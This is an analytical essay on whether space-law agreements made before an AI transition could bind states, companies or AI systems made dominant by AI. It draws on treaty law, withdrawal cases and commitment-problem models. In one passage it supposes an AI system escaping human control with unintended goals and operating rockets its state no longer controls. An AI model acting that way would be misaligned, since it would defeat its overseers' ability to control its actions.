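# Could space rules agreed before the AI transition bind actors made powerful by AI?

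## What are the rules for space, and what shift in power might they have to survive?

Space law is the international law on what states and companies may do beyond the Earth's atmosphere. Most of it rests on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a Cold War agreement. The United States, Russia and China are all parties to the treaty, which has 118 parties in total according to *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026).

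Some researchers want states to add to these rules by settling who may claim and use the resources of space before the AI transition begins. This is the period in which AI comes to do most economically and militarily important work, possibly within a few years. Several of these researchers have worked at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to handle very fast progress in AI. The obvious objection to their proposal is that whoever comes out of the transition far ahead could ignore anything it had signed.

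### The treaties

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty makes outer space "free for exploration and use by all States" on a basis of equality, and requires that exploration and use be for the benefit of all countries (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Outer Space Treaty*). Legal scholars generally do not read this as a duty to share, according to *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023). On the usual reading, no state may shut another out of space, but a state that grows rich there does not have to give the others money or technology.

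Under Article II, the non-appropriation rule, space "is not subject to national appropriation by claim of sovereignty", by use or occupation, or by any other means. A state may land on Mars, build there and stay permanently without gaining title to the ground. The drafters were hardly thinking of other stars, but Haqq-Misra points out that the wording applies equally to every region of space.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for what its private operators do in space and requires it to give them "authorization and continuing supervision". So companies have no obligations of their own under the treaty, and its rules apply to them only through governments. Haqq-Misra doubts that every government will be able to maintain this supervision as private capabilities come to rival those of state agencies, particularly on long missions far from Earth.

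Article IV forbids nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on celestial bodies. Under Article VIII, launching an object into space doesn't change who owns it, and the state that registered it keeps jurisdiction over it. A lunar base therefore belongs to whoever built it, even though the ground underneath belongs to nobody. Article XII lets states visit one another's installations on a reciprocal basis, a right no state has yet had reason to use.

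The treaty does not settle whether a miner may own what it extracts, such as ice dug out of that ground. Haqq-Misra takes Article II to permit asteroid mining as long as the miner claims no territory, and several states, including the United States, have passed laws in that spirit. The distinction works well enough for a few tonnes of ice, but less well at large scale, because a company that takes apart a whole asteroid has claimed no territory and yet has left nothing for anyone else to use. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) says it is currently unclear which private uses would breach the treaty. A United Nations working group is discussing the law of space resources, but progress is slow, according to *Space governance*, a profile of the field from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

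States have twice tried to go further. The Moon Agreement of 1979 declared the Moon and the other bodies of the Solar System the "common heritage of mankind" and would have required spacefaring states to share the proceeds under a new international regime. That requirement is one reason it failed. Haqq-Misra counts seventeen parties, none of which can launch its own spacecraft.

The Artemis Accords are a looser and more popular arrangement. NASA (2026) describes them as practical principles for cooperation among the countries that take part in Artemis, its lunar exploration programme. They are non-binding and originated outside the United Nations. Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026 (Shaw, 2026), four weeks after Albania became the 73rd. China and Russia have announced a lunar research programme with a rival framework.

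Barentine and Venkatesan, who are astronomers, not lawyers, regard the Outer Space Treaty as a weak instrument. It has no real means of enforcement and no procedure for finally resolving disputes, and parties can withdraw. They still think it is the best option available. The treaty's reliance on goodwill has arguably been tested little so far, because no party has yet been able to make serious industrial use of anything beyond Earth orbit.

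### Why AI might shift power sharply

The argument for a sudden shift in power starts with research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note that human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast. AI growth has little effect on the combined total while the AI share is small, but once that share rivals the human share, the total begins to grow at close to the AI rate. They call this burst an intelligence explosion, and think it more likely than not that it would produce a century's worth of technological progress in ten years.

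Slow experiments and scarce equipment would hold back progress. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that research effort must grow 10,000-fold over the decade instead of 1,000-fold. Their conservative projection, a ten-billion-fold increase in AI research capability, far exceeds even that. But it is an extrapolation, and nobody has seen what that much research effort yields.

Industry would follow if robots could do almost all skilled manual work, because factories could then build more factories without waiting for people. In a toy example from the same paper, automated factories take two years to reproduce themselves, and their owners use three-quarters of them to build more factories. The number of factories then grows 1.75-fold every two years, which means it doubles roughly every two and a half years.

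None of this yet implies that one actor pulls away from the rest. For that, MacAskill and Moorhouse look at growth that itself speeds up. Let an economy's output be $E(t) = e^{t^n}$, and let the leader be $c$ units of time further along the same curve as the follower. The ratio between them is

$$R(t) = e^{(t+c)^n - t^n}$$

With $n = 1$, which is ordinary exponential growth, the ratio stays fixed. With $n = 2$ and $c = 1$, it is about 20 at $t = 1$ and about 150 at $t = 2$. The follower becomes negligible compared with the leader even though it has made no mistake and has not slowed down. No one knows whether real growth would take this form, or for how long.

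In late 2026 the AI transition has not arrived, though parts of it are visible. AI agents finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at the leading AI companies. People still run the factories and the armies. In Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord* (2026), James Tillman attributes a recent speed-up in AI progress largely to models that use more computation on each task, and observes that some now keep improving when they use far more computation per task than they did in training.

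### What space adds

Earth has a radius of 6,371 km and orbits 150 million km from the Sun, so it receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. MacAskill and Moorhouse put human energy use at about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A space industry that captured a thousandth of the Sun's output would have about two million times the energy of all that sunlight. *How to Make the Future Better* puts the gain from capturing the Sun's full output at roughly a billionfold.

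In that essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that one country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority by taking resources that nobody owns, without needing to attack anyone. They cite imperial Russia as a precedent. Partly thanks to better military technology, it increased its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and the modern state still draws power from that land. They also suspect that star systems are easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first to arrive might hold them indefinitely, but they know of no standard treatment of the question.

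Arriving first takes rockets, and the United States already leads, with more than half of all launches to low Earth orbit in 2025, according to Barentine and Venkatesan. SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship, the company's very large reusable rocket, is flying, according to a podcast episode that Forethought released in November 2026 with its former researcher Avi Parrack. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts launches rather than capacity, and one Starship flight carries far more than an ordinary launch.

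The 99% estimate also depends on SpaceX developing Starship at scale. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the newest version was still in development and making test flights, and SpaceX warned in its stock-market filing, quoted in The Space Review, that developing Starship at scale could fail or be delayed. If the estimate comes true, the rockets will belong to an American company, and the treaty will reach them only through the US government's supervision.

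### Who might come out ahead

An empowered actor here means anyone whom the AI transition makes much stronger than its rivals. At the extreme, it would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on everyone else. Perhaps no one will gain such a lead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, a short working note, describes one possible outcome in which bottlenecks limit progress, competitors soon catch up and existing governments adapt to AI without much difficulty. If someone does gain such a lead, space law would affect them quite differently depending on who they are.

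The simplest case is a leading state, most plausibly the United States or China. Both are already parties to the Outer Space Treaty, so its duties apply to them directly.

A coalition of states might build the most advanced AI together. *How to Make the Future Better* prefers this to a single country's project because power would start out divided. Each member would still be individually bound by the rules, and a coalition may find it harder than a single government to agree to break one.

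A company or a small group could also win. Whoever develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has to decide whom it obeys, and the same essay expects that by default it would obey the project's own governing board. If superintelligent labour soon made up 99% of the economy, that board could become something like a world government. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a company at the technological frontier might build an automated military from scratch. Article VI would then require a government to supervise a company more powerful than itself.

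The last possibility is an AI system outside human control, with goals its makers did not intend. Such a system would not have signed any space treaty. The state its rockets came from would still be legally responsible for them, but that would help little if the state no longer controlled them.

### Three meanings of "bind"

People who disagree about whether an early agreement would bind such actors may be using "bind" in different senses. The word can mean that a rule remains legally valid, so that it is still in force and the actor is still subject to it. It can also mean that the actor complies with the rule, or that the actor behaves differently because of it.

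A treaty often remains valid when states don't comply with it, because breaking a treaty does not by itself cancel it. States may also comply only because they have little to gain from a violation. No state has declared sovereignty over the Moon since 1967, but none could have gained much by doing so. Their compliance is therefore weak evidence of whether Article II of the Outer Space Treaty would restrain a state with self-replicating factories and a thousand rockets.

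Even rules without legal force can influence what states do. The Committee on Space Research, an international scientific body, publishes non-binding standards for keeping spacecraft from contaminating other worlds, and Haqq-Misra notes that most state space agencies follow them.

The dispute over early agreements is mainly about influence on behaviour, which is the hardest of the three to establish because it requires judging what the actor would have done without the agreement.

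### What people propose to agree on

An early agreement here means any treaty, norm, law or deal about space that actors adopt before the AI transition and intend to apply after it. Proposals range from very strict rules to ones that actors would barely notice.

Outright bans are the strictest rules. States could forbid anyone to own or use any space resources, or forbid only certain types or quantities. A ban could limit the number of objects in orbit, or cover industry elsewhere in the Solar System or anything beyond it.

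An approval requirement would let an actor claim or use resources only with the consent of the United Nations or some other group of states. MacAskill and Moorhouse would permit missions beyond the Solar System only with a high degree of international consensus. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests adding such a clause to new space laws now, perhaps with an exception for verified scientific missions, on the theory that hardly anyone would object to a limit on something so remote.

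If-then rules would take effect only after a specified event, such as the start of an intelligence explosion or the space economy reaching 1% of the size of the Earth's. Accepting them today means giving up little. But everyone must be able to recognise the trigger, and the start of an intelligence explosion is not yet defined clearly enough for that. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a more precise trigger, the point at which AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers, though outsiders might struggle to measure that inside a private company.

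Any of these could carry an expiry date. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests twenty years, or a term that ends after a set amount of computation, so that the expiry does not come too late if events move quickly. Shared norms and non-binding agreements modelled on the Artemis Accords would be softer still.

Fixed shares work differently, because they divide the prize in advance. In the version that Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) sets out, the United States and China agree on a split of future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise take everything. Suppose each controls 10 units of resources today. The winner of a race would control 10,000 and the loser would fall to 1, and the odds are even. Suppose also that each side values resources logarithmically, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from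 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth the same to each side as a guaranteed holding of

$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 1} = 100 \text{ units}$$

An even split would guarantee each of them 5,000 units, fifty times as much. On these numbers, both sides prefer the even split to the race as long as each has at least an 8% chance of winning. The whole gain depends on their not yet knowing who will win. After the race, the winner could take 10,000 units instead of the 5,000 it promised to accept.

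## Why would a much stronger party keep a promise it could break?

Sceptics think it wouldn't. They would expect the winner in the last example to take all 10,000 units, because the loser couldn't make it settle for 5,000. They assume that governments and companies keep burdensome promises only when somebody can make them regret a breach, and that after the AI transition there might be nobody who could. Their argument doesn't require the winner to be unusually greedy or dishonest.

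### Doubts about early rules for space

The mildest doubt is that early rules may become irrelevant even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose a lawyer spends the 2020s working out how settlements on Mars should share water. If AI systems surpass human researchers soon afterwards, they may quickly redo that work and improve on it. If they have escaped human control, nobody will consult it. Some people who work on space governance accept much of this. They expect specific regulations to matter little after the AI transition, and they put more hope in the values of the leading space powers and in ways of coordinating that can grow with the space economy.

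Defenders of early work reply that if nothing people agree on beforehand survives the AI transition, then most attempts to improve governments or spread better values are wasted too, which is a much bolder claim. The reply is fair, but it shows only that some early work probably lasts. A limit on how much of the Solar System one actor may take would be hard to maintain, because the actor it most needs to restrain would gain the most by dropping it.

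MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves raise the more serious doubt that the stronger party would not keep its promise. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they suggest that the United States and China could in principle bind themselves, before either has superintelligence, to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits, because each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. But once superintelligence exists, they expect the winner to have no incentive to share. They see the same pattern within countries. Almost every American might agree today that no tiny group should control the government, but as it becomes clearer who could gain that much power, those people will do more to keep it.

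A party's incentive to share may disappear once it wins. Some conclude that states should make sharing deals early, but a sceptic can conclude that the deals won't last, because the winner would have as little reason to honour an old deal as to sign a new one. Whether the deals last would then depend on what makes them binding.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, applies the point to treaties in general. A state that breaks a treaty today can expect worse trade and fewer military partners, which the author considers only a slight deterrent. A state with a decisive strategic advantage wouldn't face even those consequences, because by definition the rest of the world could not constrain it. The author thinks it more than 50% likely that a country which developed superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage. Much depends on that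 figure, which is a personal judgement not based on a model.

### The realist view of rules

These doubts draw on realism, an old school of thought about international politics. Realists explain what states do mainly by how much power each state has.

Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, bases the realist case on five assumptions. No authority stands above states. Every state has some ability to attack others, and none can be certain what the others intend. States want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to do so. He argues that these assumptions together give even a peaceful state reason to fear its neighbours, rely on itself and seek as large an advantage in power as it can get. The safest state is the hegemon, which is strong enough to set and uphold the rules for others.

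Mearsheimer gives rules a modest role. He defines institutions as sets of rules about how states should cooperate and compete, and he points out that states themselves must choose to obey them. The strongest states shape the rules to keep or increase their share of world power. His example is NATO, the American-led military alliance, which he regards as a tool the United States used to manage the Soviet threat. In his view, the balance of power between the American and Soviet blocs kept the peace in Europe, and NATO was one expression of that balance.

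He thinks rivals can make arms control agreements, as the superpowers did several times during the Cold War, when the terms roughly match the distribution of power and ease each side's fear of cheating. An early agreement on space could meet those conditions when signed, but it would run into trouble if its terms suited two near-equals and one later became far stronger than the other. Choi, in a University of Chicago dissertation, predicts more generally that great powers that have gained relative power will challenge rules from an earlier era, especially rules that no longer fit the balance of power.

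Asteroid mining and other uses of space resources, on the scale that AI might open up, would soon become a matter of security as well as economics, and cooperation is harder in security. A state with a thousandth of the Sun's output would have the energy for whatever armed forces it liked. Its rivals would care less about how much they gained from an agreement than about whether that state gained more, which Mearsheimer calls a concern for relative gains. His main opponents, the liberal institutionalists, argue that institutions help self-interested states cooperate by making cheating less of a problem. But they rest their case largely on trade and the environment, and some of them expect much less cooperation in security.

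Waltz (2000) states the realist view of law in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*: "Strong states use institutions, as they interpret laws, in ways that suit them." In space, a strong state may be more likely to interpret the rules in its own favor than to break them openly. It could take most of the asteroid belt without renouncing the Outer Space Treaty, by relying on the reading of Article II that permits mining.

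NATO turned out to be an awkward example for realists. Mearsheimer reported their view that, with the Soviet Union gone, the alliance would have to disappear or rebuild itself around the new distribution of power. Waltz admits that he expected it to dwindle and eventually vanish, but it took in new members. He attributes its survival to American interests, since NATO gave Washington a hold over European states' foreign and military policies. He may well be right, but if realists can explain the alliance's survival as easily as they could have explained its collapse, NATO is poor evidence on whether institutions have any influence of their own.

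Waltz also concedes that structures "shape and shove" states without determining what they do, and that a state stronger than all others can decide whether to go along with such pressures, with little to fear in the short run. Realists therefore do not firmly predict that a dominant power would break an agreement on space, but they do predict that the agreement would not be the reason for the power's behavior.

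### The commitment problem

Mearsheimer's argument relies on fear and on uncertainty about what others intend. The political scientist James Fearon showed that promises can fail even between states that understand each other perfectly.

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war is costly, there should always be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Sometimes they fail to reach one because each side hides how strong or determined it is. In other cases they face a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit all sides but fails because one side will later be able to gain by breaking it.

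He gives the example of two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. People often cooperate because they expect to deal with each other again, but that doesn't help here, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. A winner that could permanently disable its rivals would be in the same position.

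The closest case to AI is a state whose power is about to grow. Before 1914, German leaders feared the consequences of Russia's growing army. Both sides might have preferred a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans to war, but Fearon thinks such a deal was so plainly unenforceable that nobody had reason to propose it. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a more aggressive Russian policy, so Russia would have drifted into one whatever it had intended. Fearon thinks fear of a stronger Russia made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but didn't cause the war by itself.

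A declining state in this situation fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no invasion. This fits space fairly well, since a country could come to own nearly all industry beyond Earth without attacking anyone.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind several kinds of conflict that scholars had studied separately, including coups and long civil wars. In each, two parties are dividing a stream of benefits but cannot commit to future divisions. Either can use force to lock in a share, though this destroys part of the total, and the amount each could lock in changes over time. If it changes far and fast enough, bargaining breaks down.

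Powell compares an unenforceable settlement to arbitration. Two firms in a dispute can save money by letting an arbitrator decide instead of a court, but this works only if the loser can't ignore the ruling or go to court anyway. An agreement to divide space before anyone knows who will win the AI race has the same weakness, except that the winner of the race would have the reason to break it.

### A worked case

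A simplified version of Powell's model shows how the gap arises. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, and each values a benefit that is one period away at 0.9 of the same benefit today. The whole stream is therefore worth

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.9} = 10$$

One of the states is about to become much stronger. If the declining state fights now, it wins a lasting share of 0.6 but loses 0.1 per period to the fighting, which leaves it 0.5 per period, worth 5 in total. The rising state gets the other 0.4 and loses the same amount to the fighting, so its total is 3.

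Fighting wastes 2 of the 10, so some peaceful splits would leave both states better off than a war. For example, the declining state could take 0.55 in every period and the rising state 0.45, for totals of 5.5 and 4.5.

The deal fails because of what happens in the next period. By then the rising state could win 0.9 of the prize in a fight, or 0.8 after costs, and it will not go on accepting 0.45. From that point the declining state can count on 0.2 per period at most, whatever the agreement says. The rising state can try to compensate by handing over the entire prize today, but then peace is still worth only

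$$1 + 0.9 \times \frac{0.2}{1-0.9} = 2.8$$

Fighting is worth 5 to the declining state, more than the offer, so it fights. No offer made today can be worth that much, because this one already includes all of today's prize and every credible later payment.

Powell's general condition gives the same answer. Let $T$ be the value of the whole stream and $\delta$ the discount factor. Let $M_R$ and $M_D$ be what the rising and declining states can lock in by force now, and $M_R'$ what the rising state can lock in one period later. Bargaining breaks down if

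$$\delta M_R' - M_R > T - (M_R + M_D)$$

The left side is the shift in power, here $0.9 \times 8 - 3 = 4.2$, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting, here $10 - (3 + 5) = 2$.

A smaller shift would make a deal possible. If the rising state could secure only 0.55 per period by force after the shift, instead of 0.8, it could credibly offer the declining state slightly more than 5. A slower shift would also help. Suppose the amount the rising state can lock in climbs from 3 to 8 in five equal steps, one per period. The rising state could then give up the whole prize for five periods and keep 81% of it after that, and both states would do better at every point than by fighting. The declining state would still get only 19% in the long run. The deal holds because its terms follow the change in power, which is roughly what a realist would expect of any lasting deal.

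The most a rising state can credibly promise a weaker one is the share of future benefits that it couldn't take by force. A decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case, because if the state could take all of those benefits, it couldn't credibly promise to leave any.

Although Powell and Fearon were explaining wars, a state that expected to lose the AI race might well decide not to start a war, particularly against a nuclear power. The LessWrong post raises the fear that such a state would attack before its rival reached superintelligence. But the rising state is equally limited in what it can credibly promise whether or not anyone attacks.

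The sceptics have a better case in space than in the model, where the stronger state has to fight, or at least be able to fight, for what it takes. Taking an asteroid that nobody owns requires no battle, so a breach could be easier and more tempting. Better inspection would not solve the problem by itself, because the problem arises in the model even though both states already know everything about each other.

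Space resources are also a source of power, which can make bargaining over them harder. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because the Finns believed that Stalin would use the advantage to press for more. Powell describes Fearon's surprising result that, in such cases, the two sides never fight if each small transfer changes the balance of power only slightly. Instead, the weaker side gives way bit by bit. Powell adds that bargaining can break down when a small transfer changes the balance a great deal, as the loss of a mountain pass might. The first self-replicating factory in the asteroid belt could change the balance that much. If so, an agreement would have to deal with that factory before anyone built it.

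Fearon notes that a rising state can avoid this problem by giving away or limiting some of the sources of its new strength, so that its rival has less to fear. European powers once practiced "compensation", in which a state that gained territory sometimes let others gain some too. The AI equivalent might be sharing chips or models before the gap in power opens. That would mean transferring power, which is far more to ask of a government than signing a space treaty.

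### How much would the winner gain by cheating?

How tempted the winner is to break its promise depends on what it wants. In Forethought's example of the United States and China, each side has logarithmic preferences, so it values the race only as much as a guaranteed 100 units. Giving each side 100 units would therefore be enough to satisfy both, leaving 9,800 to bargain over.

The surplus from a deal shrinks as the outcome becomes clearer. When one side has a 90% chance of winning, the surplus is about 60% of the total. At 99%, it is below 9%, and the likely winner would demand about 91% of everything before agreeing. Since new information shrinks the surplus on average, Forethought argues that both sides do best to agree early, even if one is already well ahead.

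That explains why states might sign, but not why they would comply. Forethought accepts that a party that became confident of taking most of the resources would have a strong reason to defect, and that sanctions and a damaged reputation would hardly matter to it.

Yet the preferences that make the deal attractive also make cheating less attractive. Before the race, swapping the gamble for a guaranteed 5,000 units improves each side's position, in natural logarithms, by

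$$\ln\frac{5{,}000}{100} = \ln 50 \approx 3.9$$

After the race, a winner that breaks the deal and takes everything gains only

$$\ln\frac{10{,}000}{5{,}000} = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

A winner with these preferences would not risk much for the second 5,000 units. Suppose breaking the deal carried some chance of a disaster that left the winner with 1 unit. The winner would keep the deal if it put that chance above about 7.5%. A winner that valued every unit equally would break the deal unless the chance exceeded 50%.

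If the penalty were certain and came out of the winner's resources, the shape of its preferences would make no difference, and either winner would cheat unless it stood to lose more than 5,000 units. Risk would restrain the winner with logarithmic preferences. A penalty that it felt in some other way, such as disgrace or unrest at home, might also restrain it, even if that penalty were fairly modest.

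A deal would be easier to keep if the winner had to give up less. Suppose the winner got 9,000 units and the loser got 1,000. Before either side knew who would win, with even odds and logarithmic preferences, the deal would still be worth $\sqrt{9{,}000 \times 1{,}000} = 3{,}000$ guaranteed units to each, thirty times as much as the race.

| | Loser gets 50% | Loser gets 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the deal to each side before the race (logarithmic preferences) | 5,000 units | 3,000 units |
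| Risk of disaster that would deter a winner with logarithmic preferences | 7.5% | 1.1% |
| Risk of disaster that would deter a winner with linear preferences | 50% | 10% |

The more modest deal keeps most of the insurance, and a much smaller risk would deter a breach.

A state with linear preferences and even odds of winning the race would have had little reason to sign an equal split, because it values the race at 5,000.5 units. This is mildly reassuring, since the states keenest on an equal split for its own sake would be the least tempted to break it. But a state can sign in bad faith, perhaps to slow a rival down. And the people in charge after the race may not be the ones who signed, or may want different things. A government that only wants its citizens to be rich will soon have enough, while one that wants to fill as much of the universe as possible with its own way of life may value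 the last galaxy as highly as the first.

Realists would object that both kinds of preference ignore the threat a rival poses. Under the equal split, the winner must let the loser grow until each has 5,000 units, which means giving up the lead that made it safe. The states in Mearsheimer's theory would refuse for that reason alone, even if they had no use for the extra resources. The objection is weaker against a deal that gives the loser 10%, because the winner would stay nine times as large.

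### What the sceptics take for granted

The sceptical case is strongest if the winner has a decisive lead, acts as a single unit, no longer needs anyone else and wants more than its agreed share. Each of these assumptions could turn out to be false.

The size of the lead matters most. If rivals could still catch up or retaliate, breaking an agreement would be risky, and a risk of a few per cent would be enough to deter some winners. Nobody knows how far ahead the leader would be. The closest thing to direct evidence is what happened to past treaties when one state pulled far ahead of its partners, though never by as much as some people expect from AI. It also matters how soon other states would notice a breach in space, and whether they could still respond by then.

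Fearon explicitly treats states as single actors. Real governments contain judges, legislators and generals who may refuse to go along with a breach, and in the American case a private company owns the most important rockets. The answer therefore depends partly on the strength of domestic law. But internal divisions don't always help, and Powell describes wars that happen only because factions within a country can't make credible promises to one another. If AI systems took over the work of soldiers and officials, a government might come closer to being a single actor than any has before, depending partly on what those systems would refuse to do.

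Today even the strongest countries need foreign suppliers, allies and their own workers. Forethought warns that this dependence may not last, and that even democratic countries could become autocratic once human labour has no economic or military importance. It suggests that democracies other than the United States expand their role in making semiconductors, which would give them some leverage as long as the leading country could not make the chips alone. A state that still needs others has reason to care whether treaty law gives it a respectable way out of its promises. Continuing to need others may also help explain why some international institutions have outlived the dominance of the states that founded them.

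Appetite is the hardest of the four to predict. A winner might stop at its agreed share because it had enough, because its leaders thought a breach shameful, or because its citizens would regard a breach as illegitimate. There is some evidence on how far shared norms restrain powerful states, but none on what an AI system, or a government that took most of its advice from one, would want in that position. Engineers may have some influence over what such an actor wants, which they did not have over any earlier hegemon.

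These conditions could also arise together. An actor that replaced its workers and soldiers with AI might widen its lead, end its dependence on other people and remove those who could have refused an order. No earlier dominant power could do without people, so history may make promises look safer than they would be after the AI transition.

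## Does treaty law let a state leave when circumstances change?

Treaty law does let a state leave when circumstances change, but a state hardly needs this ground in space law. Any party can leave the Outer Space Treaty on a year's notice without giving a reason, so a state made powerful by AI could withdraw and then claim the Moon without breaking the treaty. The changed-circumstances argument matters mostly for agreements with no exit clause, and an agreement made before the AI transition might lack one.

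### Leaving on notice

Article XVI of the Outer Space Treaty lets a party withdraw without anyone's approval (United Nations 2002). The party gives written notice to the three depositary governments, now those of the United States, Britain and Russia, and its withdrawal takes effect one year after they receive it.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how treaties work (FCDO, 1980), a state can withdraw only from a whole treaty unless the parties have agreed otherwise. A state that left the Outer Space Treaty to claim an asteroid would also lose its right to visit other states' lunar bases, and the remaining parties would no longer owe it their promise to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. These losses would matter to most governments, but probably not to one with a decisive strategic advantage, since it could do without other states' promises.

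The Vienna Convention came after the Outer Space Treaty, and the United States has never ratified the Convention. Its rules still apply where they restate customary international law, the unwritten law formed by what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it.

The Moon Agreement has a nearly identical exit clause, except that the notice goes to the UN Secretary-General. Saudi Arabia gave notice on 5 January 2023 and ceased to be a party exactly a year later, according to the UN's official list of parties, *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*. It was the first state to leave any of the five UN space treaties, two space lawyers write in McGill University's *The Moon Agreement*. Saudi Arabia gave no reason, but it had signed the Artemis Accords less than six months before giving notice. The lawyers read the Accords as expecting mining to start before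 there are any further international rules for it.

In *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia's withdrawal from the Moon Agreement*, Listner suspects that Saudi Arabia saw space mining as part of its future after oil and did not want to leave the business to the United Arab Emirates, which already had a law allowing it. Saudi Arabia still had to comply with the agreement during the one-year notice period, so passing a similar law before January 2024 might have been a technical breach. Listner thinks the other parties would have responded with nothing worse than "finger-wagging".

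Saudi Arabia's departure mattered little to the others, because none of the agreement's parties could launch its own spacecraft. Still, it joined in 2012, when hardly anyone was planning to mine the Moon, and left once mining began to look like a business, as a sceptic would predict.

### Who can take the United States out

The American Constitution requires the Senate's consent to join a treaty but does not specify how to leave one. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, several members of Congress sued him. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case without deciding who has the power to end a treaty. No five justices agreed on the reason for dismissal. Four called the issue a political question, meaning one for the President and Congress to settle without judges. Justice Powell thought judges could decide it,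 but only once Congress had confronted the President.

In the 19th century, the President and Congress often shared the power to withdraw the United States from treaties, but in the 20th presidents increasingly acted alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal*. Executive branch lawyers seem to have first claimed in 2020 that this power belongs to the President alone. Congress has since barred the President from withdrawing from NATO unilaterally, but that law, apparently the first of its kind, covers only one treaty. Anyone who challenged a withdrawal in court would also need standing, a personal stake that judges recognise, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) treats as a separate hurdle.

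Some scholars think presidents have no general power to end treaties on their own. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal's online forum, argues that the usual view rests on the "thin reed" of what presidents have done since *Goldwater*. That may be the better reading of the Constitution, but courts would probably not stop a president who gave notice under Article XVI. Congress can also override a treaty in American law by passing a later statute, though the country's international duties would remain.

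A few commentators already want the United States to leave the Outer Space Treaty. In an opinion article for Blaze Media, *Trump's space order shows why the Outer Space Treaty must go* (2026), Lintaro Donovan argues that withdrawal would remove the chief international obstacle to American sovereignty on other worlds and let the country develop the weapons it needs to defend its interests there. He cites the United States' withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under George W. Bush, which neither Congress nor the courts resisted. He also writes that the Supreme Court "found" treaty termination to be beyond the courts, although only four justices held that view. He admits that rivals might follow the United States out. He bases his case on competition with China and Russia and the hope of lunar mining, and doesn't mention AI. A large lead in AI would give people who share his view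 a stronger reason to act on it.

### The plea of changed circumstances

If an early agreement had no exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention would bar a party from withdrawing unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implied a right to leave. The party could still leave if every other party consented, or if they all replaced the treaty with a new one. It could also invoke another party's serious breach, or the permanent loss of something the treaty needs in order to work. If none of these grounds applied, it could plead a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62.

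Under Article 62, a state can't leave a treaty because circumstances have changed unless four conditions hold. The change must be fundamental compared with the circumstances when the parties made the treaty, and they must not have foreseen it. The original circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations they still have to perform. Even then, a state can't use this ground to leave a treaty that establishes a boundary, or if it caused the change by breaking an obligation to another party.

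The *Fisheries Jurisdiction Case (United Kingdom v. Iceland)* of 1973 is one of the few in which the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has considered this question. In 1961 Britain accepted a 12-mile fishing limit around Iceland, and Iceland agreed that either country could take a dispute over any further extension to the Court. A decade later Iceland moved to extend its limit to 50 miles. It said the 1961 deal no longer applied because fishing fleets could now catch far more and its vital interests were at stake.

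The Court accepted that a change of circumstances can end a treaty, and it cited the traditional view that a change is fundamental if it endangers a party's existence or vital development. It did not decide whether changes in fishing technology met that standard, because the only obligation at issue was to let the Court hear the dispute, and better trawlers had not made that obligation more burdensome. A change must make performance "something essentially different from that originally undertaken", but this dispute was exactly the kind the two countries had anticipated.

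The Court added that Iceland had already received what Britain promised and so could not refuse to do what it had promised in return. The same reasoning would count against a state that promised to share its gains from AI in return for a rival's chips or models, accepted them before the AI transition, and refused to share afterwards.

Hungary could cite more changes in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia, both then communist, agreed to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary abandoned its part of the work in 1989 and announced in May 1992 that the treaty would end in six days. By then communism had fallen in both countries, the project looked less profitable, and people knew more about its environmental effects. Hungary argued that these changes together were fundamental.

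The Court disagreed, though it treated Article 62 as largely a statement of customary law. Politics had mattered in 1977, but the Court found that communism was not tied closely enough to a plan for electricity and shipping to be an essential basis of the parties' consent. Profits had not fallen far enough to transform the parties' obligations. The Court didn't consider the environmental discoveries "completely unforeseen", and the treaty had clauses for adapting to them. It said a plea of changed circumstances should succeed only in exceptional cases.

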